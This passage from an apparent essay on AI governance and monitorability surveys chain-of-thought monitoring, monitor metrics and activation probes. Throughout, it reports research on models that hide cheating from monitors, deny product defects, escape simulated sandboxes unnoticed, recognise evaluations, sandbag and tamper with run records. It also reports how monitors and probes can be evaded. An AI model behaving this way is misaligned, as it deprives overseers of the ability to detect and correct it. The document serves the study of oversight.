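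A model that is wrong about one pair in six could still pass its tests if it aimed to, because it would not have to act on its best guess. It could behave well whenever a test seemed at all likely and misbehave only when it was nearly certain that nobody was testing it. A clean test record, like the database agent's ordinary first steps, would then do little to distinguish this model from a harmless one.

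*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports on the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent. UK AISI has been tracking these properties in its tests of new models, and many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This is consistent with the premise that governance needs evidence, but governments may accept that premise and still be unable to get the evidence.

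### Who has to be independent

Governments routinely rely on facts they haven't checked. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes law and science as relatively slow and costly institutions that modern states make authoritative on the facts, partly to cope with processes that nobody can fully follow. Konrad and colleagues similarly argue that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's thinking to authorise her to operate. Society relies instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, malpractice suits and the power to withdraw her licence.

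These arrangements show that a governing body can delegate the evaluation, but each still includes someone who can disagree with the person under scrutiny. A court lets the other side attack the evidence, and scientists can repeat each other's experiments. The evaluator also doesn't have to produce the evidence. Drug companies pay for and run most of their own trials but submit the data to a regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug. Rost finds nothing like this in developers' voluntary commitments. Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, which would come close to meeting the premise as long as the companies kept the promise.

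The comparison with surgeons has two weaknesses. Surgeons are examined by other surgeons, but examiners of AI may come to know less than the system they are examining and need other AI systems to help them. Also, an incompetent surgeon harms only her own patients, and a medical board can learn from her first few mistakes before she makes many more. A fault in a popular model is present in every copy at once, so it could cause a million mistakes in an afternoon.

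### Outputs that people can check

Konrad and colleagues define the open-box fallacy as the demand that evidence about a model's mechanism decide whether anyone may use the model. They argue that understanding the mechanism is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently. They also argue that it is insufficient if, for instance, nobody monitors the system, answers for it or has the power to withdraw it.

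Konrad and colleagues cite a study of a clinical model that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside the model and how well its output reflected that information. They reasonably conclude that understanding does not guarantee control. But the result weakens the case for using interpretability to repair models more than the case for using it to get a warning. A hospital that detected the hazard inside the model could discard the answer and call a doctor.

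In place of the open box, they propose authorising each use of a model separately, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex problem those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A use would need six things before it could go ahead:

- a defined domain
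- outputs that someone can check
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing the system

Each of the six items scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score is the overall score. A hospital system with only five of them would score 0, even though its average would be 0.83, and could not go ahead until someone supplied the sixth.

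This is a good reply to anyone who wants a full account of a model's workings before a bank or hospital may use it. It is a weaker reply to the argument that governance depends on legibility, because several of the six conditions require people to learn a good deal about the system. Someone has to recognise wrong outputs, notice when performance drifts, give applicants reasons they can appeal against, and decide when to withdraw the system. Under the proposal, people would study the mechanism less and what happens when the system is in use more.

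Konrad and colleagues also concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that this evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. Concealed harm is one of the four kinds in the last premise, so on this point the two sides mostly disagree about how often such cases will arise.

### Medicines

Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Regulators still approve medicines whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that they work and are safe enough. It seems odd to hold an AI model that sorts X-rays to a stricter standard.

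Trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect has probability p in each patient, the chance that a trial of n patients includes no case is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A trial therefore needs roughly 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one in a thousand. Because of this limit, regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval and can withdraw them. For AI devices, this monitoring is limited. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 FDA-approved devices (9%) had a forward-looking study planned for after their release.

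Applied to AI, the same formula gives a more hopeful result than the fourth premise suggests. Detecting serious harm that an agent does once in ten million tasks would take about 30 million test runs. Developers can run models on this scale, though no drug trial could be that large. Rarity alone then only makes the harm more expensive to detect, provided that the test tasks resemble real ones and that someone or something can recognise the harm when it occurs.

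Concealment is a bigger problem. A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and then 30 million clean runs may be evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Drug trials avoid this difficulty because an aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's kitchen and cannot react to being tested. Irreversible harm is another problem. Regulators learn more about a drug when it injures its first patients, which is tragic but workable if there are a few dozen of them and the drug can be taken off the market. Waiting for harm is not an acceptable way to learn about a failure that shuts down a country's power grid.

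Medicines are a good precedent for AI systems whose failures people can see and correct, which covers much ordinary use. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) calls for accountability to place more emphasis on monitoring outcomes, so that people who encounter problems can help improve the systems. If a chatbot gives wrong opening hours, such monitoring would do more to fix the problem than studying the chatbot's activations.

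### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a dangerous product or activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The court doesn't have to decide what an agent intended or whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. An insurer can set premiums based on past claims without knowing why they occurred. Together, strict liability and insurance could put a price on bad behaviour even if nobody understands it.

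US law is some way from this. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

Even under the strictest liability, a claimant must still prove that a particular system caused the harm. The Philadelphia police could connect their false tip to Claude only because Anthropic told them.

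Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. If a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, a tenth of the total. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap. But an insurer would have no history of trillion-dollar claims to work from, so it would have to examine the company and, like other overseers, understand the model before it could set a premium.

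Where strict liability works well, it does so partly because it gives the developer a reason to find out what its system will do. Someone still has to understand the model, though it may be the developer rather than the court. This still saves effort, because the developer has the best access to the model and the state doesn't have to match its expertise.

### How strong a claim survives

The claim that legibility is necessary for all governance does not survive. Compute caps, outright bans and locked databases work without it, and strict liability and checks on outputs can work with very little. Someone might retreat to the claim that legibility is merely helpful. That is true, but it would put legibility on a par with a bigger budget, and some of what governments are trying to do is impossible without it:

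- deciding whether to release or keep using a system whose failures would be concealed or irreversible
- applying a rule that depends on deception or intention
- finding the cause of a failure, so that a repair holds outside the test
- giving people reasons for decisions about them

So legibility is necessary for some functions of governance. The first three follow from the problems with judging by outcomes. The fourth has a different basis, and would remain even if a system never made a mistake. Rane explains in *AI's growing due process problem* that due process in the United States includes a right to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and to contest them openly. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* similarly treats AI as democratically legitimate only if an identifiable human has authority over its decisions and people can see enough to contest them. An accurate score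 would not give a defendant either that human authority or the information needed to contest the decision.

In this argument, legibility is necessary in the sense that a state owes it to people, since states can and do govern without it. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores although the court could not verify the secret method behind them. It required written warnings and ruled that the scores must not determine the sentence. Sentencing continued, but Rost rates its legitimacy as strained.

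How much of governance falls under these four functions depends on what people use AI for. They may make up most of the governance of agents that write software and operate other companies' systems with little supervision, but they hardly matter for a system that recommends films.

### Reading without the power to intervene

Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control. Someone who reviews what a system did last week exercises oversight, but only someone who can change what it does has control. In its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability, UK AISI likewise pairs knowing whether systems do what people intend with being able to intervene when they don't.

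UK AISI is an example of the difference. It has considerable expertise and has tested some of the most advanced models before release, but Rost grades it as failing on corrigibility because it can't compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute to shared standards instead.

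The IAEA has a similar problem despite its excellent measurements. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations, and the agency depends on the UN Security Council for enforcement. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes a gap in who controls deployment inside AI companies. The public record identifies a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit ends, but none that can reverse the approval.

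A made-up example shows what legibility and the power to block releases each contribute. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, that releasing a safe model brings society 10 units of benefit, and that releasing a dangerous one does 200 units of harm. If developers release everything, the average result per model is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If inspectors can identify every dangerous model but can't stop its release, the result stays at −11 unless publicity shames the developer into holding it back. A regulator who can block releases but can't tell the models apart should block them all, for a result of 0. A regulator with both abilities blocks only the dangerous models, and the result is 9.

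Power without legibility thus prevents the harm but also gives up the benefits, and a government under pressure to allow useful models may not keep blocking everything for long. Real tests make mistakes, so suppose one catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the regulator blocks whatever the test flags, the safe models that get through add 8.1 in benefit and the dangerous ones do 2 in harm, for a net benefit of 6.1. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and it catches only half of them, the harm rises to 10 and the net result is −1.9, worse than the 0 from blocking everything. With these numbers, the test has to catch about 60% of dangerous models before the regulator should rely on it.

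## Reading a model's written reasoning

A model that recognises a safety test may pass it without being safe, but it may also write in its chain of thought that it has recognised the test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives this as one reason to read the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published the paper in July 2025. It called written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but a fragile one because it depends on how developers currently build and train models.

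### Why the text can be informative

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which a calculation moves through the layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as a word that the model writes and then reads as new input. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, a model can take without writing. If a model could take 10 such steps at a time, a 50-step calculation would need at least four intermediate results in the text. The chain of thought serves as working memory, like the paper used for long multiplication.

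This argument shows that the text must contain something the model uses, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle give ordinary words its own meanings, but models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words in their chain of thought much as people do.

Models also tend to write down what they intend even when they don't have to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" in the reasoning of models that went on to cheat. One model that followed instructions planted on a webpage wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers, so the reasoning can contain things that training would discourage in an answer.

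Monitoring a model's written reasoning is more reliable when the task requires the model to reason in writing than when the model merely tends to, because it can't simply stop doing what the task requires. But only harms that take a lot of reasoning impose this requirement, and even then the incriminating part might be short enough to leave out. When Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police, the task was easy enough that it didn't have to write down why, so anyone reading its reasoning would have depended on its tendency to explain itself.

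### Readable, faithful and sufficient

Whether an overseer can rely on a chain of thought depends on three properties:

- it is readable if a person or another model can follow it
- it is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action
- it is sufficient for a monitor if the monitor can tell from it whether the model is misbehaving in some particular way

A model's written reasoning can be readable, or "legible" as papers on the subject often call it, and still mislead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that often set out a general solution to a problem in readable but false reasoning, then wrote a program that merely contained the answers to the tests.

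A text can also be sufficient without being completely faithful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written reasoning. A monitor that can do simple arithmetic doesn't need the missing step. OpenAI, where Guan and colleagues work, therefore cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring, partly because complete faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

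The effect of written reasoning on a model's answer can be partly measured. Anwar and colleagues cut chains of thought off at successive points, let the model continue from each, and checked whether an extra stretch of reasoning changed the probability of its final answer by at least 10 percentage points. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on difficult science questions. Only 42% of the chains of thought contained any such stretch. The other 58% may still be accurate, because the model may have approached its answer gradually or had it before writing anything. But an overseer shouldn't assume that each paragraph of reasoning contributed to the answer in the way it appears to.

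### Hints and penalties

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced an answer without relying on the model's own explanation. One way is to ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. In experiments of this kind in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that reasoning models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

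This is good evidence that a chain of thought is not a full record, but weaker evidence that a model could plan something elaborate without writing about it, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* criticises faithfulness tests in general because most of them use simple questions, and because they don't distinguish reasoning a model has to write out from reasoning it tends to write out.

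OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model in training for writing about cheating in its reasoning can remove the incriminating text while the cheating continues. This can happen because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest. Suppose a coding model gets one point for passing the tests and loses one if a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. If the model can solve the problem honestly one time in ten, honest work scores 0.1 points on average. Cheating scores zero if the model writes about it and one point if it doesn't.

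Anwar and colleagues made such a model on purpose, so that they could try to repair it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to pass programming tests while evading a monitor, and picked out a version that did this often. It cheated in 86.3% of its runs, and a monitor that read its reasoning flagged only 1.4% of those. The monitor flagged 2.9% of the runs without cheating, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that the model had *not* cheated. (This was a deliberately bad case, and the rates don't describe models in ordinary use.)

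Models can learn to reason less openly even when training doesn't penalise openness. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-OSS-120B first learned from training documents to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. None of these further documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and nothing in the training rewarded it. The model kept denying defects, and its reasoning became less open about it. Ordinary training data may include articles about AI monitoring, so this influence is difficult to keep out.

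### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues released much of the data and code that OpenAI uses to measure monitorability. There are three kinds of test. In intervention tests, researchers change the model's prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect the effect on the model's behaviour. In process tests, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its answer, such as the method it used on a maths problem. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to identify a feature of the result. One of these tests uses impossible programming tasks, which give the model an incentive to fake success.

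OpenAI's metric, g-mean2, is the square of a geometric mean. It multiplies the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags by the share of the other runs that it correctly leaves alone. Here is how five imaginary monitors would score on 1,000 runs, 100 of which contain misbehaviour:

| Monitor | Hits (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 900) | Calculation | g-mean2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
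| Flags everything | 100 | 900 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 50 | 450 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Strict about evidence | 60 | 9 | 0.6 × 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Quick to suspect | 80 | 90 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |

Plain accuracy would make the monitor that flags nothing look respectable, because it is right about 90% of the runs. Multiplying the two rates gives it a score of zero. But the score does not account for how common misbehaviour is. If only one run in a thousand were bad, the quick monitor would still score 0.72, although fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. About one in eighteen of the strict monitor's flags would be correct, so a company with few human reviewers might prefer it despite its lower score. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests using measures of monitor performance to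 decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

Intervention tests are further complicated because some models would have given the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 6 of the runs without the hint and 24 of the runs with it. The hint raised the rate from 20% to 80%, so it accounts for about three-quarters of those 24 answers, and a monitor should not be expected to find its influence in the rest.

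If a hint has no effect, it will still appear to have one on about half the problems by chance. The monitor then has to find an influence that isn't there, and its score falls. This happened in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. One of OpenAI's models seemed to become harder to monitor late in its training, but the researchers read the samples and found that it had mostly been making mistakes. They now use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether a hint had a real effect and the other 12 to score the monitor. Under this rule, they report no score for the later part of that training, because too few problems show a real effect. Readers should therefore check that the hints had a real effect before concluding from a lower score that a model has become less open.

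Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure that takes fewer resources. An ordinary language model rates a chain of thought for legibility, meaning readability, and for coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text contains. Anwar and colleagues use a version in which each rating runs from 0 to 4. A 4 for legibility means a person can fully understand the text without help, and a 4 for coverage means the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. They combine the two ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a text that scores 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage gets 0 overall.

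This is easy to run on any model whose reasoning is available, and it needs no examples of misbehaviour. But the judge can't see the process that produced the text, so a clear, complete argument that the model made up after settling on its answer could score 4 on both counts. The intervention tests might catch this, because the researchers know at least one thing that influenced the answer.

### Whether models can control what they write

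A chain of thought that is faithful today would still be a poor basis for oversight if the model could choose what to leave out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability in 13 reasoning models. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower-case letters or avoiding a certain word.

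*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, reports that models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models usually understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it, but kept failing. They controlled their answers much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its output.

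Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Models scored slightly higher when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but acknowledged that writing in lower case on request is only a stand-in for hiding a harmful aim. It also said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

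By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had examined controllability at several stages of development, along with models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. It found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase controllability, and so can training on text that other models have written. In the March study, the controllability of one small open-weight model had fallen by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths problems. Evidently that result doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general, and the reassurance it offered was premature.

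The November study also found that models reason better without a chain of thought if their base model has lower perplexity, which means it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but thinks that together they suggest models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The link with perplexity may be the hardest part to address, because developers can choose what to reward in a model's reasoning but are unlikely to give up better prediction, which is the purpose of the first stage of training.

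### The results of December 2026

In December, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI published measurements from the institute's tests of new models. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

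These minutes estimate how hard the problems are for people. They don't measure how many dependent steps a model needed, so it would be wrong to infer that Astra can do seven times as much secret planning as its predecessors. But the necessity argument applies only to tasks that are too hard to do without writing, and it no longer covers a large class of problems. A harmful plan that would take a person half an hour to think through may no longer have to appear in the text.

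UK AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, which fits OpenAI's finding in March that models have less control over longer reasoning. All of these models were following explicit instructions. The institute gave no figures on how often models omit things unprompted, which would matter more for oversight.

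If written reasoning becomes less useful, overseers will have to rely more on actions, so the institute also tested a monitor that could see models' actions but not their reasoning. The models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused the task in 64% of its runs. If that refusal rate also held for the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. Simple escapes are the greater concern, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

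Models are also increasingly aware of their readers. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of its runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Such remarks are useful because they show overseers not to put much weight on the test. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote markedly less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present, which is less helpful to overseers.

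The developers' own reports agree with the institute's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reported that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with records of their runs, but they reasoned openly about doing so, and METR found no evidence that they had altered the reasoning text.

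Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of its runs and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, while a new model misbehaves in 0.5% and the monitor catches half. The new model misbehaves a quarter as often, but its misbehaviour goes unnoticed in slightly more runs (0.25% against 0.2%). A developer who counted only the caught cases would overestimate the improvement, seeing a roughly sevenfold drop (from 1.8% to 0.25%) when the real drop was fourfold.

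Judgements differ on how long the text will remain useful. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop being able to do its present job within a year, and that OpenAI has no promising backup. UK AISI is less pessimistic. It considers monitoring still useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

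### The pressures that experts foresaw

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study that drew on interviews with 25 experts, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It described chains of thought as the most informative signal that monitors have. Taylor writes that the likelihood ratings are the researchers' own judgements. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research.

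Some of the pressures on written reasoning come from ordinary training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that reasoning could drift away from normal language as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because human writing and human ratings then have less influence on the result. Developers may also reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Even a reward based only on the answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both, and a model that learns to make its answers look good may do the same with its reasoning.

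New designs would add to these pressures. Models might store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions, so that the model in use would differ from the one an auditor had examined.

The most drastic change would be latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal state without writing its thoughts down. In one form, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back in as the next input, instead of choosing a word at the end of each pass. The chain of dependent steps can then grow as long as the task requires without producing any text, so the working-memory argument fails completely.

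The experts disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant. The architectures are attractive because a single word carries far less information than the thousands of numbers from which the model chose it. It is hard to predict whether hidden reasoning will work well enough in large models to justify the change. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the spread of hidden reasoning would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight available today.

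They also disagreed about how much this would matter. Part of the dispute is whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring only a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. If they could, losing the chain of thought would make models harder to understand but would be tolerable for safety. The sandbox results are some evidence against relying on actions alone, although a real deployment would presumably have stronger barriers than the weakest ones the institute simulated. Another dispute is whether a model that behaves badly in a scenario designed to encourage bad behaviour would do the same in real use. Chains of thought are part of the evidence because they may show whether the model treated the scenario as real.

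Taylor's personal view is that present oversight is "Not great, not terrible". Overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, often through its reasoning or because it admits what it did. They have much more trouble when the model is unaware of the fault, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Even an honest chain of thought can't be expected to reveal this kind of fault.

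These uncertainties limit what a developer can claim. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relies on reading a model's reasoning has to show that the reasoning is monitorable and that the model could not cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. The second condition was easier to meet when models could solve nothing harder than six-minute problems without writing out their reasoning. If a model's reasoning stops being readable, the paper suggests training a second model to translate it into text, but someone would then have to show that the translation is accurate.

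### Keeping the text out of the rewards

The simplest remedy is not to train the chain of thought directly. OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong direct pressure on it in training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, all else equal, "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", and that they publish evaluations of monitorability. *Loss of Oversight* recommends more generally that developers keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that they have an independent check on what training has done.

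The rule against penalising a model's reasoning is hard to follow. Suppose a developer never penalises reasoning but uses a monitor to find cheating, fixes the flawed task that allowed it, and trains a new model. After many rounds, the remaining kinds of cheating will tend to be those the monitor misses. Publishing the chain of thought would let users spot and report problems, but it would also give the company legal and reputational reasons to make the text look harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation for either course.

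Long reasoning also costs money to produce, and developers can save some of it by rewarding brevity. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps to reason more briefly, its average monitorability on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Some developers will think the saving justifies this modest loss. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts such trades in principle. For example, a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and only slightly reduced its monitorability. The paper recommends that developers measure any loss of monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They might, for instance, go back to an earlier version if the later one has become hard to read.

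Leaving a model's written reasoning alone protects its tendency to write openly, but doesn't address the growing range of problems that models can solve without writing.

### Training for informative reasoning

As a more active remedy, Anwar and colleagues propose training models so that their reasoning reveals more about what they will do. Any reward for pleasing a monitor may teach the model to fool the monitor, so they leave the monitor out. They instead reward *mutual information*, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known.

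To estimate it, they have the model attempt the same prompt several times. They then calculate how probable each output would have been after its own chain of thought and after the chains of thought from all the attempts. The reward for an attempt is

reward = (1 / length of output) × log [P(output | its own reasoning) / average P(output | reasoning from each attempt)]

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question with a one-word answer. The first answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other attempts. The average is 0.25, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.25, or about 1.16. If the answer were equally probable after all four pieces of reasoning, the ratio would be 1 and the reward 0, because the reasoning would not help a reader predict the answer.

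Attempts whose reasoning is already in the most informative quarter earn no extra reward for improving, so training focuses on the rest. The training also penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning change too much from what they were originally. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by developing a private code, and its reasoning would predict the output only for a reader who knew the code.

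Anwar and colleagues tried the method on the two deceptive models described above. The last column is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

| Model | Misbehaviour, before → after | Share caught by the monitor | Misbehaviour that went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that cheats on tests | 86.3% → 26.6% of runs | 1.4% → 37.4% | 85.1% → 16.7% |
| Support model that denies product defects | 55.6% → 24.5% of runs with a defect | 39.5% → 93.1% | 33.6% → 1.7% |

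False alarms on the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer text alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a version rewarded only for length wrote about as much, and the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. The coding model mostly shifted to a different kind of reasoning that led it to write correct programs, rather than learning to disclose its cheating. It solved 48.6% of the problems properly, up from 11.2%. In the model that had learned to reason briefly, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the saving in length. On competition maths it recovered only 24%.

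The method also helped with a model that nobody had tampered with, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Monitors read part of its reasoning and predicted whether it would give an unsafe answer to a harmful request. On one set of requests, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 64% to 75%. A simple probe of the model's activations also improved.

These results are promising, but they come from fairly small or open-weight models, mostly on tasks that take a single answer. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown whether the gains survive further training or a model that adapts to evade monitoring, and applying the method to long agent runs would be expensive. Many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought that training for honesty and openness could become a central part of oversight, but they disagreed about whether habits learned in training would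 carry over to real use.

A more basic limitation is that the reward covers what the model will do but not why. The database agent could earn it by announcing each step accurately, even if it meant to steal the data.

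## Reading a model's internal computations

The database agent would still choose its steps through calculations in its activations, whatever it announced. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls monitoring activations promising, because they correspond to the model's reasoning and the model has difficulty controlling them. Anyone with white-box access can record the activations exactly, but it is hard to work out what thousands of numbers per word mean.

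### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input and estimates whether some property is present. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes three steps:

1. Researchers collect attack requests and harmless requests, label them, run them through the model and save the activations from one of its middle layers.
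2. A program chooses a weight for each number in an activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for attacks and low for harmless requests. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far an activation lies along it.
3. The probe computes this sum for each word of a new request and averages the results. If the average exceeds a chosen threshold, the company can block the request or examine it further.

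The score of an activation x is w · x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. An activation of (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, a probability of 82%. An activation of (0.2, 0.6) would score −1.2, a probability of 23%.

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. Google DeepMind's best probes were about as accurate as a classifier that used all of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The company now runs such probes in Gemini. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe results to the larger classifier led to fewer errors than using either one alone, though the error bars were wide.

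A high score means that a request resembles the labelled attacks in whatever respect best separated them from the harmless examples. The overseer has to trust that this respect is the one that matters, and that it still separates attacks from harmless requests when the requests are unlike the examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, partly because the score is averaged over every word. If a ten-word attack scores 6 per word and ordinary text scores −1, the attack averages 6 on its own, but a thousand-word document containing it averages −0.93, and the probe misses it. New designs that use the highest-scoring words or passages work better on long requests, but they did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

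### Probes for lies

People can label a request for malware by reading it, but lies are harder to label because the label depends on what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) target only statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They exclude statements that are true but misleading, and make no claim about intent. In most of their training examples, the text itself shows whether the model believed its statement. For instance, a tool returned one result and the model reported another. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood.

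To check an agent, researchers interrupt it after each tool request with a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, first as "No" and then as "Yes", and a probe scores the model's activations for each. A large difference between the two scores suggests that "No" would be a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes, which read a model's internal computations, on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. Given one step that served the side task and one that didn't, their best probe rated the first more suspicious 98.7% of the time in one set of environments. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions, without its chain of thought, did so 97.7% of the time. The probe's lead was narrow, and one of the comparisons left out commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because they blocked too many requests.

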